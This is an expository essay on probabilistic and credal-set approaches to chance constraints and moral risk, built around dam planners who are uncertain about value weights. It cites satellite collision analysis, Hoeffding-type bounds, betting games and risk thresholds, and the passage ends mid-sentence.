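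Operations researchers combine Bayesian methods with chance constraints, but for a different purpose. Chen, Ma and Ji (2023), in *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals*, start with a family of distributions and use a credible interval for its parameters to decide which members to protect against. They build an uncertainty set that keeps the violation probability below the tolerance under all those members. Their data are independent draws from one true distribution in the family, and the prior covers only that distribution's parameters, so it supplements the sampling distribution without replacing it.

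### Credences that nobody can score

Forecasters are calibrated if events they consider 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, Martin (2016) treats calibration as essential when scientists draw conclusions from data. Calibration gives readers a scale for interpreting someone's degrees of belief and limits how often those beliefs mislead.

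Checking a small credence takes many cases with known outcomes. To be 95% confident that violations happen at most 1% of the time, an auditor would need about 299 cases with no violations. Satellite operators can attempt something like this, because two satellites either collide or they don't. The planners have no such cases, because nobody knows the correct weights.

De Finetti's approach does not require a track record, because coherence is a relation among a person's credences at one time. But coherence is easy to achieve, and the planners with credences of 5% and 0.5% are both coherent. A score would be the natural way to choose between them.

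The planners could test their credences on related questions that do get settled, such as how their own weights will change after six months of public hearings. If they gave a credence of 1% to changes that would put a plan over the limit, and such changes happened in 10% of cases, they would learn that they are overconfident. Passing the test would be less informative, because it would not detect errors that remain after the hearings.

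### Confidence that grows with ignorance

Spreading subjective probability over a wider range of possibilities can lower a computed risk. Aerospace engineers discovered this when estimating the risk of satellite collisions, and *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) traced it to the use of probability for uncertainty that is not random.

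In a simplified version of the problem, two satellites collide if they pass within a distance R of each other, where R is their combined radius. Tracking data give an estimate of their relative position in two dimensions, with a normal error of standard deviation S in each. An analyst with no prior information usually adopts a flat prior, which spreads credence evenly over all positions. After seeing the data, the analyst's credences form a bell curve around the estimate. The credence in a collision is highest when the estimate points to a direct hit, and even then it is only

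1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

When the tracking uncertainty S is ten times the satellites' combined size R, the computed collision probability is at most 0.5%. The analyst will therefore be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the data show and even if a collision is imminent. Worse tracking makes the analyst even more confident. Balch and colleagues report that the uncertainty is usually more than ten times the combined size.

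A low alarm threshold helps less as S grows relative to R. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. In the simplified model, that threshold detects 91% of impending head-on collisions when S = 10R and 65% when S = 20R. When S exceeds about 34R, it detects none, because no data could raise the computed probability above the threshold.

Balch and colleagues contrast this with a case where the same mathematics makes sense. If two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster gives one of them a push of random size and direction, a more variable push really does make a collision less likely, because the push moves the satellite. Ignorance of the path has no effect on where the satellite goes. Similarly, if 200 coin flips really decided the dam's weights, the flips would tend to cancel, but the weights are fixed, and the planners' ignorance of them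 does not make the errors cancel.

The false confidence theorem generalizes the satellite case to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability density over an unknown quantity. For any level of belief short of certainty, there is some false proposition to which the method will almost always assign at least that much belief. To prove this, we can choose a region around the true value so small that the method almost never assigns it much belief. The proposition that the true value lies outside this region is false, but the method almost always assigns it nearly all the belief.

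That proof alone should not worry anyone much, since few people care whether a quantity lies outside a tiny interval. The dispute is over which propositions of practical interest are affected. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that the worst cases occur when the quantity of interest is a nonlinear function of several unknowns. In one example, the true product of two unknowns is 10, and the analyst has one observation bearing on each. The posterior almost always assigned less than half its probability even to an interval as wide as 4 to 16. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) also reports false confidence in many propositions that look innocuous.

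*Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) gives a partial answer for normal data and a flat prior. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a disc does. Propositions that place the truth outside a convex region, such as "no collision", are prone to false confidence, while linear propositions are basically safe.

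The dam's constraint is linear, so the lists of weights that break the limit all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If a planner's credences are normal and centred on a safe list, spreading them more widely raises the credence in a violation towards 50%, so the satellite problem does not arise.

Ignorance can again get a plan approved if the rule for rejecting it is more complicated. Suppose the agency rejects a dam only if it breaks seven limits at once, each depending on different weights. A planner who knows nothing about those weights might give each breach a credence of 50% and treat the breaches as independent. The credence that all seven happen is then 1/128, or about 0.8%, so the dam passes at a tolerance of 1%.

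Independence can have a similar effect even with a single linear limit. Suppose one concern could add or remove up to 200 units of disvalue, and a planner who knows nothing more spreads credence evenly over that range. The credence that it adds more than 46 units is 38.5%. If the planner divides the concern into 200 parts that can each add or remove up to one unit, and gives every part an independent, evenly spread error, the credence that they add more than 46 units in total falls below one in 100 million, even though the planner has learned nothing new.

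Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the problem to vague priors combined with nonlinear quantities such as distance. They recommend confidence distributions, which look like posteriors but come from the sampling behaviour of the estimate, so that one-sided claims are wrong only as often as stated. In their example, two satellites collide if they come within a distance of 2, and the true distance is 1.99. With an estimated distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the flat prior gives a 90% interval from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes a collision, while the confidence distribution gives one from 0 to 8.63, which includes it.

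In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021), Martin, Balch and Ferson accept that this works for collisions but show that it fails for other claims. If the true distance is 2, the confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They prefer degrees of belief that need not add up to 100%, so that poor data can leave both "collision" and "no collision" with little support. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) replies that the theorem does not cover confidence distributions that put positive confidence on a single value, and that guarding against every false proposition is unnecessary and has drawbacks. In *Space Oddity?* (2021), Elkantassi and Davison find that the collision probability can be badly biased, and estimate the distance between the satellites instead.

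The planners cannot use any of these remedies, because each relies on the known statistical behaviour of tracking errors, and the planners have no comparable data about their weights.

A subjectivist's best reply is that a sincere prior does not create false confidence. Martin agrees in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), provided the prior probabilities are real and part of the model; if they are artificial, he says, there are no guarantees. An analyst who truly believed that the satellites could be anywhere over a vast region would be right to think a collision unlikely. So the objection applies to priors that people adopt by default. A prior that treats the errors in 200 weights as independent and evenly spread would usually be one of these, since the planners would abandon it if the first dozen errors were in the same direction.

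### Cautious policies under a distribution of rewards

Researchers who train AI systems have used credences about reward functions for some time. In BROIL, an early method, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, take a prior or posterior distribution over reward functions and look for a policy that does well on average without doing terribly under the less likely ones. They measure the bad cases by conditional value at risk. At a level of 95%, a policy's value at risk is the return that it reaches or exceeds with 95% probability, and its conditional value at risk is the average return in the worst 5% of cases. BROIL maximizes

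λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk),

where the user chooses λ between 0 and 1.

Unlike a violation probability, conditional value at risk depends on the size of a breach. The worst 1% of error sums average about 38 units for the dam with independent fair coins and about 79 for the planner with a 5% credence in a harmful tilt. If the planner wanted the dam to stay within the limit on average in the worst 1% of cases, these figures would replace the budgets of 34 and 71. Conditional value at risk is also easier to optimize. Brown and colleagues solve their problem by linear programming, whereas optimizing value at risk is NP-hard.

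In one of their experiments, a factory decides when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing is cheap on average but could be very expensive once the machine is old. The researchers drew 2,000 cost functions from a prior. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and a level of 99%, it always replaced parts when the machine was in the oldest of four states, and sometimes when it was in the middle two.

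In another experiment, an agent saw one demonstration of a route over white cells and had to decide whether to cross red ones. The cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell when the researchers measured risk by the agent's own return, since white cells might also carry penalties, but it avoided red when they measured risk relative to the demonstrator's return. Both policies used the same posterior, so a credence about rewards does not by itself determine which policy is cautious. Brown and colleagues also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

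The cautious score of Hahami and colleagues comes from a similar idea. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays a cost for moving away from p:

the minimum, over all Q, of E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The adversary does best by multiplying p by exp(−r/β) and normalizing the result, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives the score described earlier, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], which equals μ − σ²/(2β) if p is normal with mean μ and variance σ².

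The caution comes from the adversary, not from Bayesian reasoning. Hahami and colleagues also derive a purely Bayesian version, in which the agent treats a high reward as evidence of acting optimally and averages over its uncertainty. The sign flips, giving μ + σ²/2β, so uncertainty makes an action more attractive.

For the cautious formula, Hahami and colleagues require a model that gives a real distribution of rewards, whose variance tracks the model's epistemic uncertainty. The short version of the formula also requires that distribution to be normal, and the dam example shows how much this can matter. With β = 10, independent errors give a penalty of about 10 units. Including the 5% credence in a harmful tilt raises the variance of the sum from 200 to 558 and the normal formula's penalty to 28 units. The exact formula gives 39 units because the tilt adds a second hump to the distribution,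 far out on the harmful side.

The formula also computes the variance for each response separately. If an error adds the same amount of uncertainty to every response, it lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The penalty could therefore fail to correct for a bias shared across the whole reward model, even if the posterior represented that bias perfectly.

### Credences about unknown and indeterminate values

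If values are unknown, credences can replace the sampling distribution, because a violation is a definite event to which a planner can assign a probability. But the bound justifies a budget of 34 only for a planner who would keep treating the remaining weights as even bets after finding repeated errors in the same direction. Any other planner needs to consider how large a shared tilt might be and how likely it is. If the planner's credence in a harmful tilt exceeds the tolerance, the tilt's size largely determines the budget, and the planner will need to protect a roughly fixed share of the weights, however many there are. The resulting figure is binding on that planner and anyone who shares their prior.

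If values are indeterminate, there may be no fact about whether the dam breaks the limit. A ticket that pays a dollar if it does would then have terms too unclear for even a perfectly informed referee to settle. The judgements behind the bound would also lose their meaning, because an error is a distance from a correct weight and there would be no correct weight.

A planner can still have credences about which value functions are admissible. For example, she might be 70% confident that the dam keeps the limit under all of them, 5% confident that it breaks the limit under all of them, and 25% confident that it keeps the limit under some and breaks it under others. Her credences in "definitely keeps" and "definitely breaks" add up to only 75%. This resembles the non-additive belief that Balch and colleagues recommend for satellites, although the remaining 25% here comes from indeterminacy rather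 than poor data.

The bound has a limited use here too. If each weight has a highest admissible value, the planner can be wrong about what that value is. If 0.6 of each half-width reflects indeterminacy and 0.4 reflects uncertainty about where the admissible range ends, the planner needs full protection against the indeterminate part to keep to the limit under every admissible list. That takes 200 × 0.6 = 120 units. The budget applies only to the rest, and adds about 14 units (0.4 × 33.9) if errors about the end points are independent, or about 28 with the 5% credence in a harmful tilt. The total margin is between 134 and 148 units, most of which no probability can reduce. This assumes that the admissible range has a sharp end, which Weatherson's argument about vague boundaries gives some reason to doubt.

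## Can a set of probability distributions replace the sampling distribution?

The two planners who put the probability of a violation at 5% and 0.5% had no data that could settle their disagreement. They can still reach a decision if they adopt a credal set that contains both opinions and impose an ambiguous chance constraint, which caps the upper violation probability at ε. Here the upper probability is 5%, so the dam does not meet the constraint when ε is 1%.

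Operations researchers also call such a constraint distributionally robust. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information*, distinguish this pessimistic version, which must hold under every distribution in the set, from an optimistic version, which must hold under at least one. The dam would pass the optimistic version because of the second planner. Researchers have almost always studied the pessimistic one. In the usual model, a true distribution exists, and the set contains every distribution that fits what the modeller knows about it, such as its mean and range.

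The planners have no true distribution for a credal set to contain. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Weak and Strong Laws of Large Numbers for Coherent Lower Previsions*, describe how such a set can be read either as the candidates for an ideal distribution that isn't known exactly or as a record of the prices at which a person would trade. Suppose a ticket pays η dollars, and the holder has to pay if η is negative. The upper expectation of η is the lowest price at which the person would sell the ticket, and the lower expectation is the highest price they would pay for it. De Finetti required the two prices to be equal, but here they can differ, and the person may refuse to trade at any price in between. The price reading needs no true distribution, so it can apply to weights that aren't drawn from one.

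### The same formula from weaker assumptions

Suppose that values are unknown and the planners judge that each of the 200 errors has an upper expectation of zero, meaning that no distribution in their set gives any error a positive mean, although some may give it a negative one. They also judge that the errors satisfy epistemic irrelevance, meaning that learning the earlier errors on the list would not change the planners' upper and lower expectations for the next error or for any function of it.

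Cozman (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities and Laws of Large Numbers under Epistemic Irrelevance*, proves a version of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, for exactly this situation. Write Ē for the upper expectation, and let Bⱼ be the width of the range of Xⱼ. Under irrelevance, the upper probability that

(X₁ − Ē[X₁]) + … + (Xₙ − Ē[Xₙ]) ≥ t

is at most exp(−2t² / (B₁² + … + Bₙ²)).

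A scaled error lies between −1 and 1, so its range has width 2 and the squares add up to 4n. With upper expectations of zero and t = Γ, the bound becomes

exp(−2Γ²/4n) = exp(−Γ²/2n).

This is Bertsimas and Sim's formula, and the budget for a 1% tolerance is again 42.9. But the planners no longer need symmetric errors, exact probabilities or frequencies.

The proof follows the original one closely. Markov's inequality holds under each distribution in the set, so it also holds for upper probabilities. The next line used independence to turn the average of a product into a product of averages. Irrelevance gives an inequality instead:

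Ē[exp(θη₁) × … × exp(θηₙ)] ≤ Ē[exp(θη₁)] × … × Ē[exp(θηₙ)].

Once the planners know the first 199 errors, the upper expectation of the last factor is the same number whatever those errors are, so it can move outside the expectation. The same step then removes the 199th factor, and so on. (This step relies on a technical condition, which holds automatically if each error can take only finitely many values.) By a lemma of Hoeffding's, if a quantity X lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean of at most zero, the mean of exp(θX) is at most exp(θ²/2). The original proof derived the same bound from symmetry, and the remaining algebra is identical.

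Planners who suspect that they underrated the harms can allow each error an upper expectation of 0.1. The upper expectations then sum to 20, and the budget rises to 20 + 42.9 = 62.9. The planners only have to rule out distributions in which an error's mean, given any earlier errors, exceeds 0.1. They don't have to estimate the average error. De Cooman and Miranda had already proved a similar inequality, but its exponent is only an eighth as large, which would raise the 42.9 to about 121.

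### What irrelevance allows

If errors are independent, the next error has the same distribution whatever the earlier ones were. De Cooman and Miranda point out that irrelevance fixes only the set of distributions, so the appropriate distribution within the set can change with every result. In *Concentration inequalities and laws of large numbers under epistemic and regular irrelevance*, Cozman (2010) calls irrelevance much weaker than independence under each distribution.

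For example, suppose the errors behave like fair coin flips until their running total reaches 34, after which every remaining error is zero. The later errors depend on the earlier ones, but the next error always has a mean of zero, so a credal set that satisfies irrelevance can contain this distribution. With a budget of 33.9, which the binomial bound allows for independent errors, the plan now fails if the total ever reaches 34. This has a probability of about 1.6%, above the tolerance of 1%. So the sharper binomial bound does not carry over to credal sets, although the exponential bound does.

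Irrelevance rules out the dependence that most worried the planners. De Cooman and Miranda describe it as a judgement that one cannot learn from past observations. Planners who suspect a shared tilt of 0.3 can satisfy this assumption only by setting the upper expectation at 0.3 from the start, because a long run of harmful errors could raise it that high. The budget is then 60 + 42.9 = 102.9, compared with 71 for the planner who gave a harmful tilt a credence of 5%.

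The definition of irrelevance also needs care, as Cozman shows with a set built from three distributions. In the dam's terms, they could be:

- every error is −1;
- every error is −1 with probability 95%, and every error is +1 with probability 5%;
- the errors are independent, and each is +1 with probability 5%.

Irrelevance must hold for every finding that has positive probability under at least one distribution in the set. If it had to hold only for findings that have positive probability under every distribution, findings of harmful errors would be excluded, because the first distribution gives them zero probability, and the set would satisfy the condition. Each error has an upper expectation of −0.9. With a budget of 46, the inequality would then put the upper violation probability below 10⁻⁵⁵, but the second distribution makes it 5%.

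### A proof by betting

The formula can also be derived from a game that involves no probability distribution. In Vovk (2018), *Hoeffding's inequality in game-theoretic probability*, a forecaster announces a range for the next number and a price for a ticket that pays that number. A gambler buys or sells as many tickets as they like, and then another player reveals the number. The players see one another's moves.

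Suppose that the planners act as the forecaster and price a ticket on each of the 200 errors at zero. A gambler starts with one dollar and always holds 0.226 tickets for every dollar they currently have. An error of +1 increases their capital by 22.6%, and an error of −1 reduces it by 22.6%. If 123 errors are +1 and 77 are −1, the errors sum to 46, and the gambler ends with

1.226¹²³ × 0.774⁷⁷ ≈ 208 dollars.

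The general strategy sets θ = Γ/n. Between −1 and 1, the curve exp(θη) lies below the straight line that joins its end points, and the gambler can earn a straight-line payoff by holding the right number of tickets. Vovk uses this to show that the gambler can multiply their capital by at least exp(θη − θ²/2) in each round. After n rounds, the gambler has at least

exp(θ × (η₁ + … + ηₙ) − nθ²/2).

If the errors sum to Γ or more, the gambler has at least exp(Γ²/2n) dollars, which is 198 dollars for the dam. The gambler never risks debt.

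In this theory, the upper probability of an event is the smallest stake that a gambler can turn into at least one dollar whenever the event happens, without risking debt. Half a cent is enough here, so the upper probability of a violation is at most 0.5%.

*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) traces the link between bets and distributions back to Pascal and Fermat. Both valued the position of a player who must win two remaining matches to collect 100 dollars. Fermat listed the four possible sequences of results, found that only one wins, and valued the position at 25 dollars. Pascal reasoned backwards through the stakes and reached the same figure, because someone with 25 dollars can bet it all at even odds on the first match, bet the resulting 50 on the second, and end with 100 if the player wins both.

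Frongillo proves that the two methods agree in a broad class of games of finite length. The smallest sufficient stake equals the highest probability of the event over all distributions under which the gambler cannot expect a profit. A credal set corresponds to such a game only if switching from one of its distributions to another partway through gives a distribution that is also in the set. For example, a set that contains only the distribution for 200 fair coins and the distribution for 200 biased coins does not qualify.

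In the betting game, irrelevance means the planners keep the price at zero however many harmful errors they have seen. Vovk lets the forecaster change the price every round, but the inequality then limits how far the errors exceed those prices rather than how far they exceed zero. Planners who raised their price to 0.3 after a run of harmful errors would lose less to the gambler, but this would not protect the dam, because they had to choose its margin before the first round.

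### Bets that nobody settles

When someone does reveal the numbers, we can use the game to test the forecaster. If a weather forecaster's prices let a gambler turn one dollar into 198, the prices were probably bad. *Imprecise Probability Trees* (De Cooman and Hermans, 2008) connects betting games with credal beliefs and uses its version of the inequality to derive a score for forecasters that depends only on forecasts for situations that arose.

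Nobody can score the planners this way, because nobody ever observes the errors in their weights. If values are unknown, the gambler's winnings are a definite sum that no one can calculate. The inequality still implies that, given their judgements, the planners should be willing to sell a ticket that pays one dollar on a violation for any price above half a cent, but they will never lose money for being wrong. If values are indeterminate, the tickets have no definite payoff for a set of distributions to describe.

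The planners could bet on something that will be settled, such as the verdicts of a citizens' panel that reviews the weights one at a time. But the bound would then limit only how far the panel's weights exceed the planners' weights, not how far the correct weights exceed them.

### The cost of dropping irrelevance

Planners who reject irrelevance must allow more joint distributions. If two events each have probability 1/2 and we know nothing about how they are related, the probability that both happen can be anything from 0 to 1/2. With 200 errors, not knowing how they are related makes a small budget useless.

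Suppose that the credal set contains every joint distribution in which each error is +1 or −1 and has a mean of zero. With a budget of 33.9, the plan fails if the errors sum to at least 34, which takes 117 harmful errors. The quantity 200 + η₁ + … + η₂₀₀ is never negative and averages 200. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 234 with probability at most

200/234 ≈ 85%.

One distribution in the set reaches this limit. With probability 200/234, exactly 117 of the 200 errors, chosen at random, are harmful, and otherwise none are. Each weight on its own still has an even chance of being too low, since 200/234 × 117/200 = 1/2.

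Raising the budget barely helps. The upper violation probability is still 81% with a budget of 46 and 50% with a budget of 199, and only full protection brings it below 1%. The lower violation probability is zero for all these budgets, because the set also contains a distribution in which exactly 100 errors are always harmful. The planners' judgements about single weights therefore provide almost no information about the dam, even though they are as precise as possible.

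### Who decides how large the set is?

The planners need a budget of anywhere from 42.9 to 200, depending on which distributions they put in the set. They have to choose the set by judgement because they have nothing to measure.

In *Distributionally robust possibilistic optimization problems* (Guillaume, Kasperski and Zieliński, 2021), experts can supply the judgement by giving every scenario a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, with at least one scenario at 1. The upper probability of an event is the highest degree of any scenario in it. One example has eight scenarios, with degrees of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose these are eight lists of weights, and the dam breaks its limit only under the last. The upper violation probability is then 10%, so the dam fails at a tolerance of 1%. Unlike under irrelevance, adding more concerns does not make the errors cancel. The dam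 fails if it breaks its limit under even one list with a degree above 0.01.

Guillaume and colleagues use a milder requirement, which is that the expected total must stay within the limit under the worst distribution in the set. If the dam's total disvalue is 90 under the first seven lists and 150 under the last, the worst expected total is

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 150 = 96,

and the dam meets a limit of 100. But a resident of the valley might give the last list a degree of 1. The worst expected total would then be 150, so the decision depends on who counts as an expert.

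The set can also hold one distribution for each planner, which preserves disagreements that averaging would distort. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can be applied to two weights. Two planners each judge the errors in the weights to be independent, but one gives each weight a probability of 1/3 of being too low and the other gives it 2/3. When their distributions are averaged, each weight has a probability of 1/2 of being too low, and the probability that both are too low is 5/18. Independence would require 1/4, so the errors are dependent under the average even though both planners judge them to be independent.

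A set containing just these two opinions satisfies irrelevance, because neither planner would learn anything about one weight from another. If each error is +1 or −1, the upper expectation is 1/3, and the dam's budget becomes 66.7 + 42.9 = 109.6. The planners don't have to choose between their opinions, but they have to protect permanently against the more pessimistic one.

### Sets that do not learn

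To avoid arbitrary choices, the planners might include every distribution. They would then be unable to learn. Suppose a planner compares two hypotheses: each weight has a 65% chance of being too low, or each has a 50% chance. If 15 of the first 20 settled weights turn out to be too low, the odds of the 65% hypothesis rise by a factor of

(0.65/0.5)¹⁵ × (0.35/0.5)⁵ ≈ 8.6.

Updating raises a prior probability of 1% to 8% and one of 99% to 99.9%, but it leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Every posterior probability in between still comes from some prior, so a planner whose probabilities filled the whole range from 0 to 1 ends with the same range. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Levi discussed it as early as 1980.

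Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of lower and upper expectations, accepts the result as a fair consequence of complete ignorance, but adds that nearly vacuous sets can still lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if the planner's probabilities start between 1% and 99%, and 75 of 100 settled weights are too low, the lower end rises to 99.8%. Susanna Rinard concludes more strongly that a completely vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to change the learning rule so that it removes distributions under which the evidence was extremely unlikely.

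All of these replies help only once evidence arrives. Planners who start at 1% instead of 0 make a choice that would soon stop mattering if 100 weights were settled, but nobody will settle that many weights for them.

New evidence can even widen the range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose every distribution in the set gives the wetland's weight an even chance of being too low, whether or not the river's weight is too low. The probability that the river's weight is too low ranges from 0 to 1 across the set. A reviewer then discovers that either both weights are too low or neither is. Under each distribution, the probability that the wetland's weight is too low now equals the earlier probability for the river's, so it also ranges from 0 to 1 across the set. If each error is +1 or −1, the upper expectation of the wetland's error rises from 0 to 1.

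Roger White takes examples like this as evidence against credal sets. Defenders reply that each distribution in the set is updated correctly on the evidence, and that people who disagreed about the river would end up disagreeing about the wetland in the same way. For the planners, an honest inquiry can increase the margin they need.

### Choosing between plans

A cap on the upper violation probability rules out some plans, but the planners may still have several to choose from. Suppose they know that they underrated either the village or the wetland, but not both, and their probabilities that it was the village range from 0.2 to 0.8. One large dam would flood the wetland and another would flood the village. Each is worth 10 if they weighted the flooded place correctly, and nothing if they underrated it, because the dam would then break the limit. A small dam floods neither and is worth 4.

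| Plan | Expected value if the probability is 0.2 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the wetland | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Flood the village | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Small dam | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maximin chooses the plan with the highest lower expectation, which is the small dam. Maximality rules out a plan only if some other plan is better under every distribution, so it allows all three. E-admissibility, Levi's rule, allows only plans that are best under at least one distribution. It rules out the small dam because the better of the two large dams is worth at least 5 under every distribution.

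A supporter of E-admissibility can object that maximin picks a plan that is not best under any distribution in the set. A supporter of maximin can answer that only the small dam guarantees more than 2. If the planners are willing to flip a fair coin between the large dams, the expected value is 5 under every distribution, and all three rules then reject the small dam. But that value is an average over the coin's two outcomes, and the dam they build may still break the limit.

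Quaeghebeur, Shariatmadar and De Cooman, in *Constrained Optimization Problems under Uncertainty with Coherent Lower Previsions*, apply maximin and maximality to problems with an uncertain constraint, and consider maximality the better justified of the two. A plan earns its benefit f if it satisfies the constraint and a penalty value L, lower than any benefit, if it does not. Maximin then selects the plan with the highest

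(f − L) × (lower probability of satisfying the constraint).

The penalty L replaces the tolerance. For example, suppose one plan has a benefit of 10 and a lower probability of 0.9, while another is completely safe and has a benefit of 8. The riskier plan wins 9 to 8 if L is 0, but the safe plan wins 28 to 27 if L is −20. If the credal set is vacuous, maximin picks the most beneficial plan that satisfies the constraint in every case, which amounts to full protection.

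Adam Elga's objection to credal sets concerns sequences of choices. Suppose one of the dam agency's projects loses 10 units of value if the wetland matters more than expected and gains 15 otherwise, and a second project does the reverse. Together they are certain to gain 5. If the agency's probabilities range from 0 to 1, each project's expected value ranges from −10 to 15. An agency that applies maximin to one project at a time rejects both and gives up the certain gain. Elga argued that no rule for credal sets could forbid this, and that beliefs should therefore be precise.

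Other philosophers found rules that do forbid rejecting both projects, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that merely permit it. They argue that the stricter rules give odd results elsewhere, and that Elga's argument would also show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong. An agency that knows the second project is coming can also avoid the loss by assessing both together.

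### Known rewards and uncertain outcomes

Some recent work on AI uses credal sets for learning. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees the outcome of each choice. In Kosoy and Pathak (2026), *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, each arm has a credal set of outcome distributions, and an adversary can pick any distribution from that set in each round. The learner doesn't know the sets in advance, and its performance is compared with that of someone who knows them and always plays the arm with the best worst case.

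Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a linear version of the problem. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard. They are motivated by AI alignment. An agent surrounded by other agents as complex as itself cannot expect any of its exact hypotheses about the world to be true, but one of its credal sets might still describe the world correctly.

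*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small agent built on similar principles. The agent averages over some hypotheses using prior weights, but treats others as having no meaningful probabilities and plans for the worst of them. In an environment with this second kind of uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners.

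Both papers use sets of distributions to represent uncertainty about what will happen, and take the worth of each outcome as given. Kosoy and Pathak's learner knows the reward function, and Aryal and colleagues evaluate policies with a specified return function. A modeller could formally treat the reward function as part of the unknown outcome, but Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm learns by observing outcomes, and the planners never observe what a wetland is worth. Kosoy and Pathak also note that their learner can safely remain ignorant of possibilities that the adversary never uses. The planners cannot rely on this, because a mistake about the wetland's worth could do harm at every dam they build without ever showing up in an outcome.

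## Should any probability of violating a value be tolerated?

Even if the planners agree on what a violation probability means and put the dam's at 0.5%, they still need a reason to accept it. Engineers usually have one because the same constraint comes up many times, each violation does limited damage, and someone can make up for it afterwards. For example, a shop that runs out of bread one day in a hundred loses a few sales that day and can offer its customers a voucher.

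### Hard and soft constraints

Zhu and Bertsimas argue in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) that the right amount of protection depends on the constraint. They study plans that adjust as uncertain numbers become known. In their example, an operator expects 2 units of renewable power in each of two periods and divides each period's power between two uses. Expensive imports from the grid can cover any shortfall.

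Suppose the operator prepares for a total shortfall of at most 1 unit across two periods. A fixed plan delivers only 2 units, because the missing unit could fall in either period. A flexible plan delivers at least 3 by giving one use a full unit in each period and the other use whatever is left. But if a single period falls short by more than 1 unit, the flexible plan would have to send a negative amount of power to the second use, which is impossible.

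Zhu and Bertsimas would protect the ban on negative flows against every shortfall up to the full 2 units, and keep the smaller uncertainty set for the supply constraint. The two uses then share any shortfall equally. The flows never turn negative, and the plan still delivers at least 3 units. In general, they reserve deterministic guarantees for hard constraints, which must never fail. For softer constraints, which can tolerate limited violations "if backup resources exist", they use the familiar bound exp(−Γ²/2n).

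If the limit on the dam's disvalue is hard, the planners need a budget of 200. To call it soft, they would need reasons like the engineers'. Repetition doesn't help much, because an error in one list of weights can affect every decision that uses the list. A budget of 46 does bound the damage, since total disvalue can exceed the limit by at most 154 units, but that is a large excess, and the bound assumes that the half-widths are right.

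Compensation is also difficult. The grid operator can see a shortfall and import power, but nobody observes an error in the weights, so nobody knows when to pay or how much. If the planners later learn that they undervalued what was lost, money may make up for a house but cannot bring back an extinct fish.

Some principles from the ethics of risk could still support a tolerance. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) lists several, including informed consent, the possibility of repair or compensation, and membership of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk. Van de Poel adds that moral uncertainty can itself be a reason to choose plans that people can adjust later. A tolerance is therefore easier to defend for a reservoir that the agency could later drain.

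### Zero tolerance and thresholds

Ethicists have a parallel debate about absolute prohibitions, which are rules that hold whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how much risk of breaking such a rule its supporters can accept. If they accept none, a duty to keep promises forbids practically everything, because any action might break a forgotten promise. If they forbid only actions that are certain to break the rule, the duty almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is to set a threshold for acceptable risk, which works like ε.

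Zero tolerance is less extreme for the dam, since full protection is possible. But it could rule out every plan, including leaving the river alone, if each plan breaks at least one limit under at least one admissible list.

A threshold needs its own justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports the common complaint that thresholds are arbitrary. It is hard to see what principle would set the acceptable risk of killing an innocent person at 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%.

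### Acceptable risks that add up

Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a different problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers on separate paths are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. The marksman believes it is right to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely wrong to kill someone who is a threat through no fault of their own. Each skier is innocent with probability p, independently of the other.

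Suppose the threshold is 10% and p is 8%. The marksman may shoot either skier. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² = 15.4%,

so the marksman may not shoot both. It might help to judge the two shots separately, but the marksman may be skilled enough to kill both skiers with one bullet, which makes a single act with a risk of 15.4%. It seems odd that the number of bullets should matter.

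Optimizers face the same arithmetic. An individual chance constraint limits the probability of violating one constraint, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability of violating at least one of several. Geng and Xie use Boole's inequality to connect them: the joint probability is at most the sum of the individual ones. How close it comes to that sum depends on how the violations are related. With 100 constraints and a 1% violation probability for each, the possibilities are:

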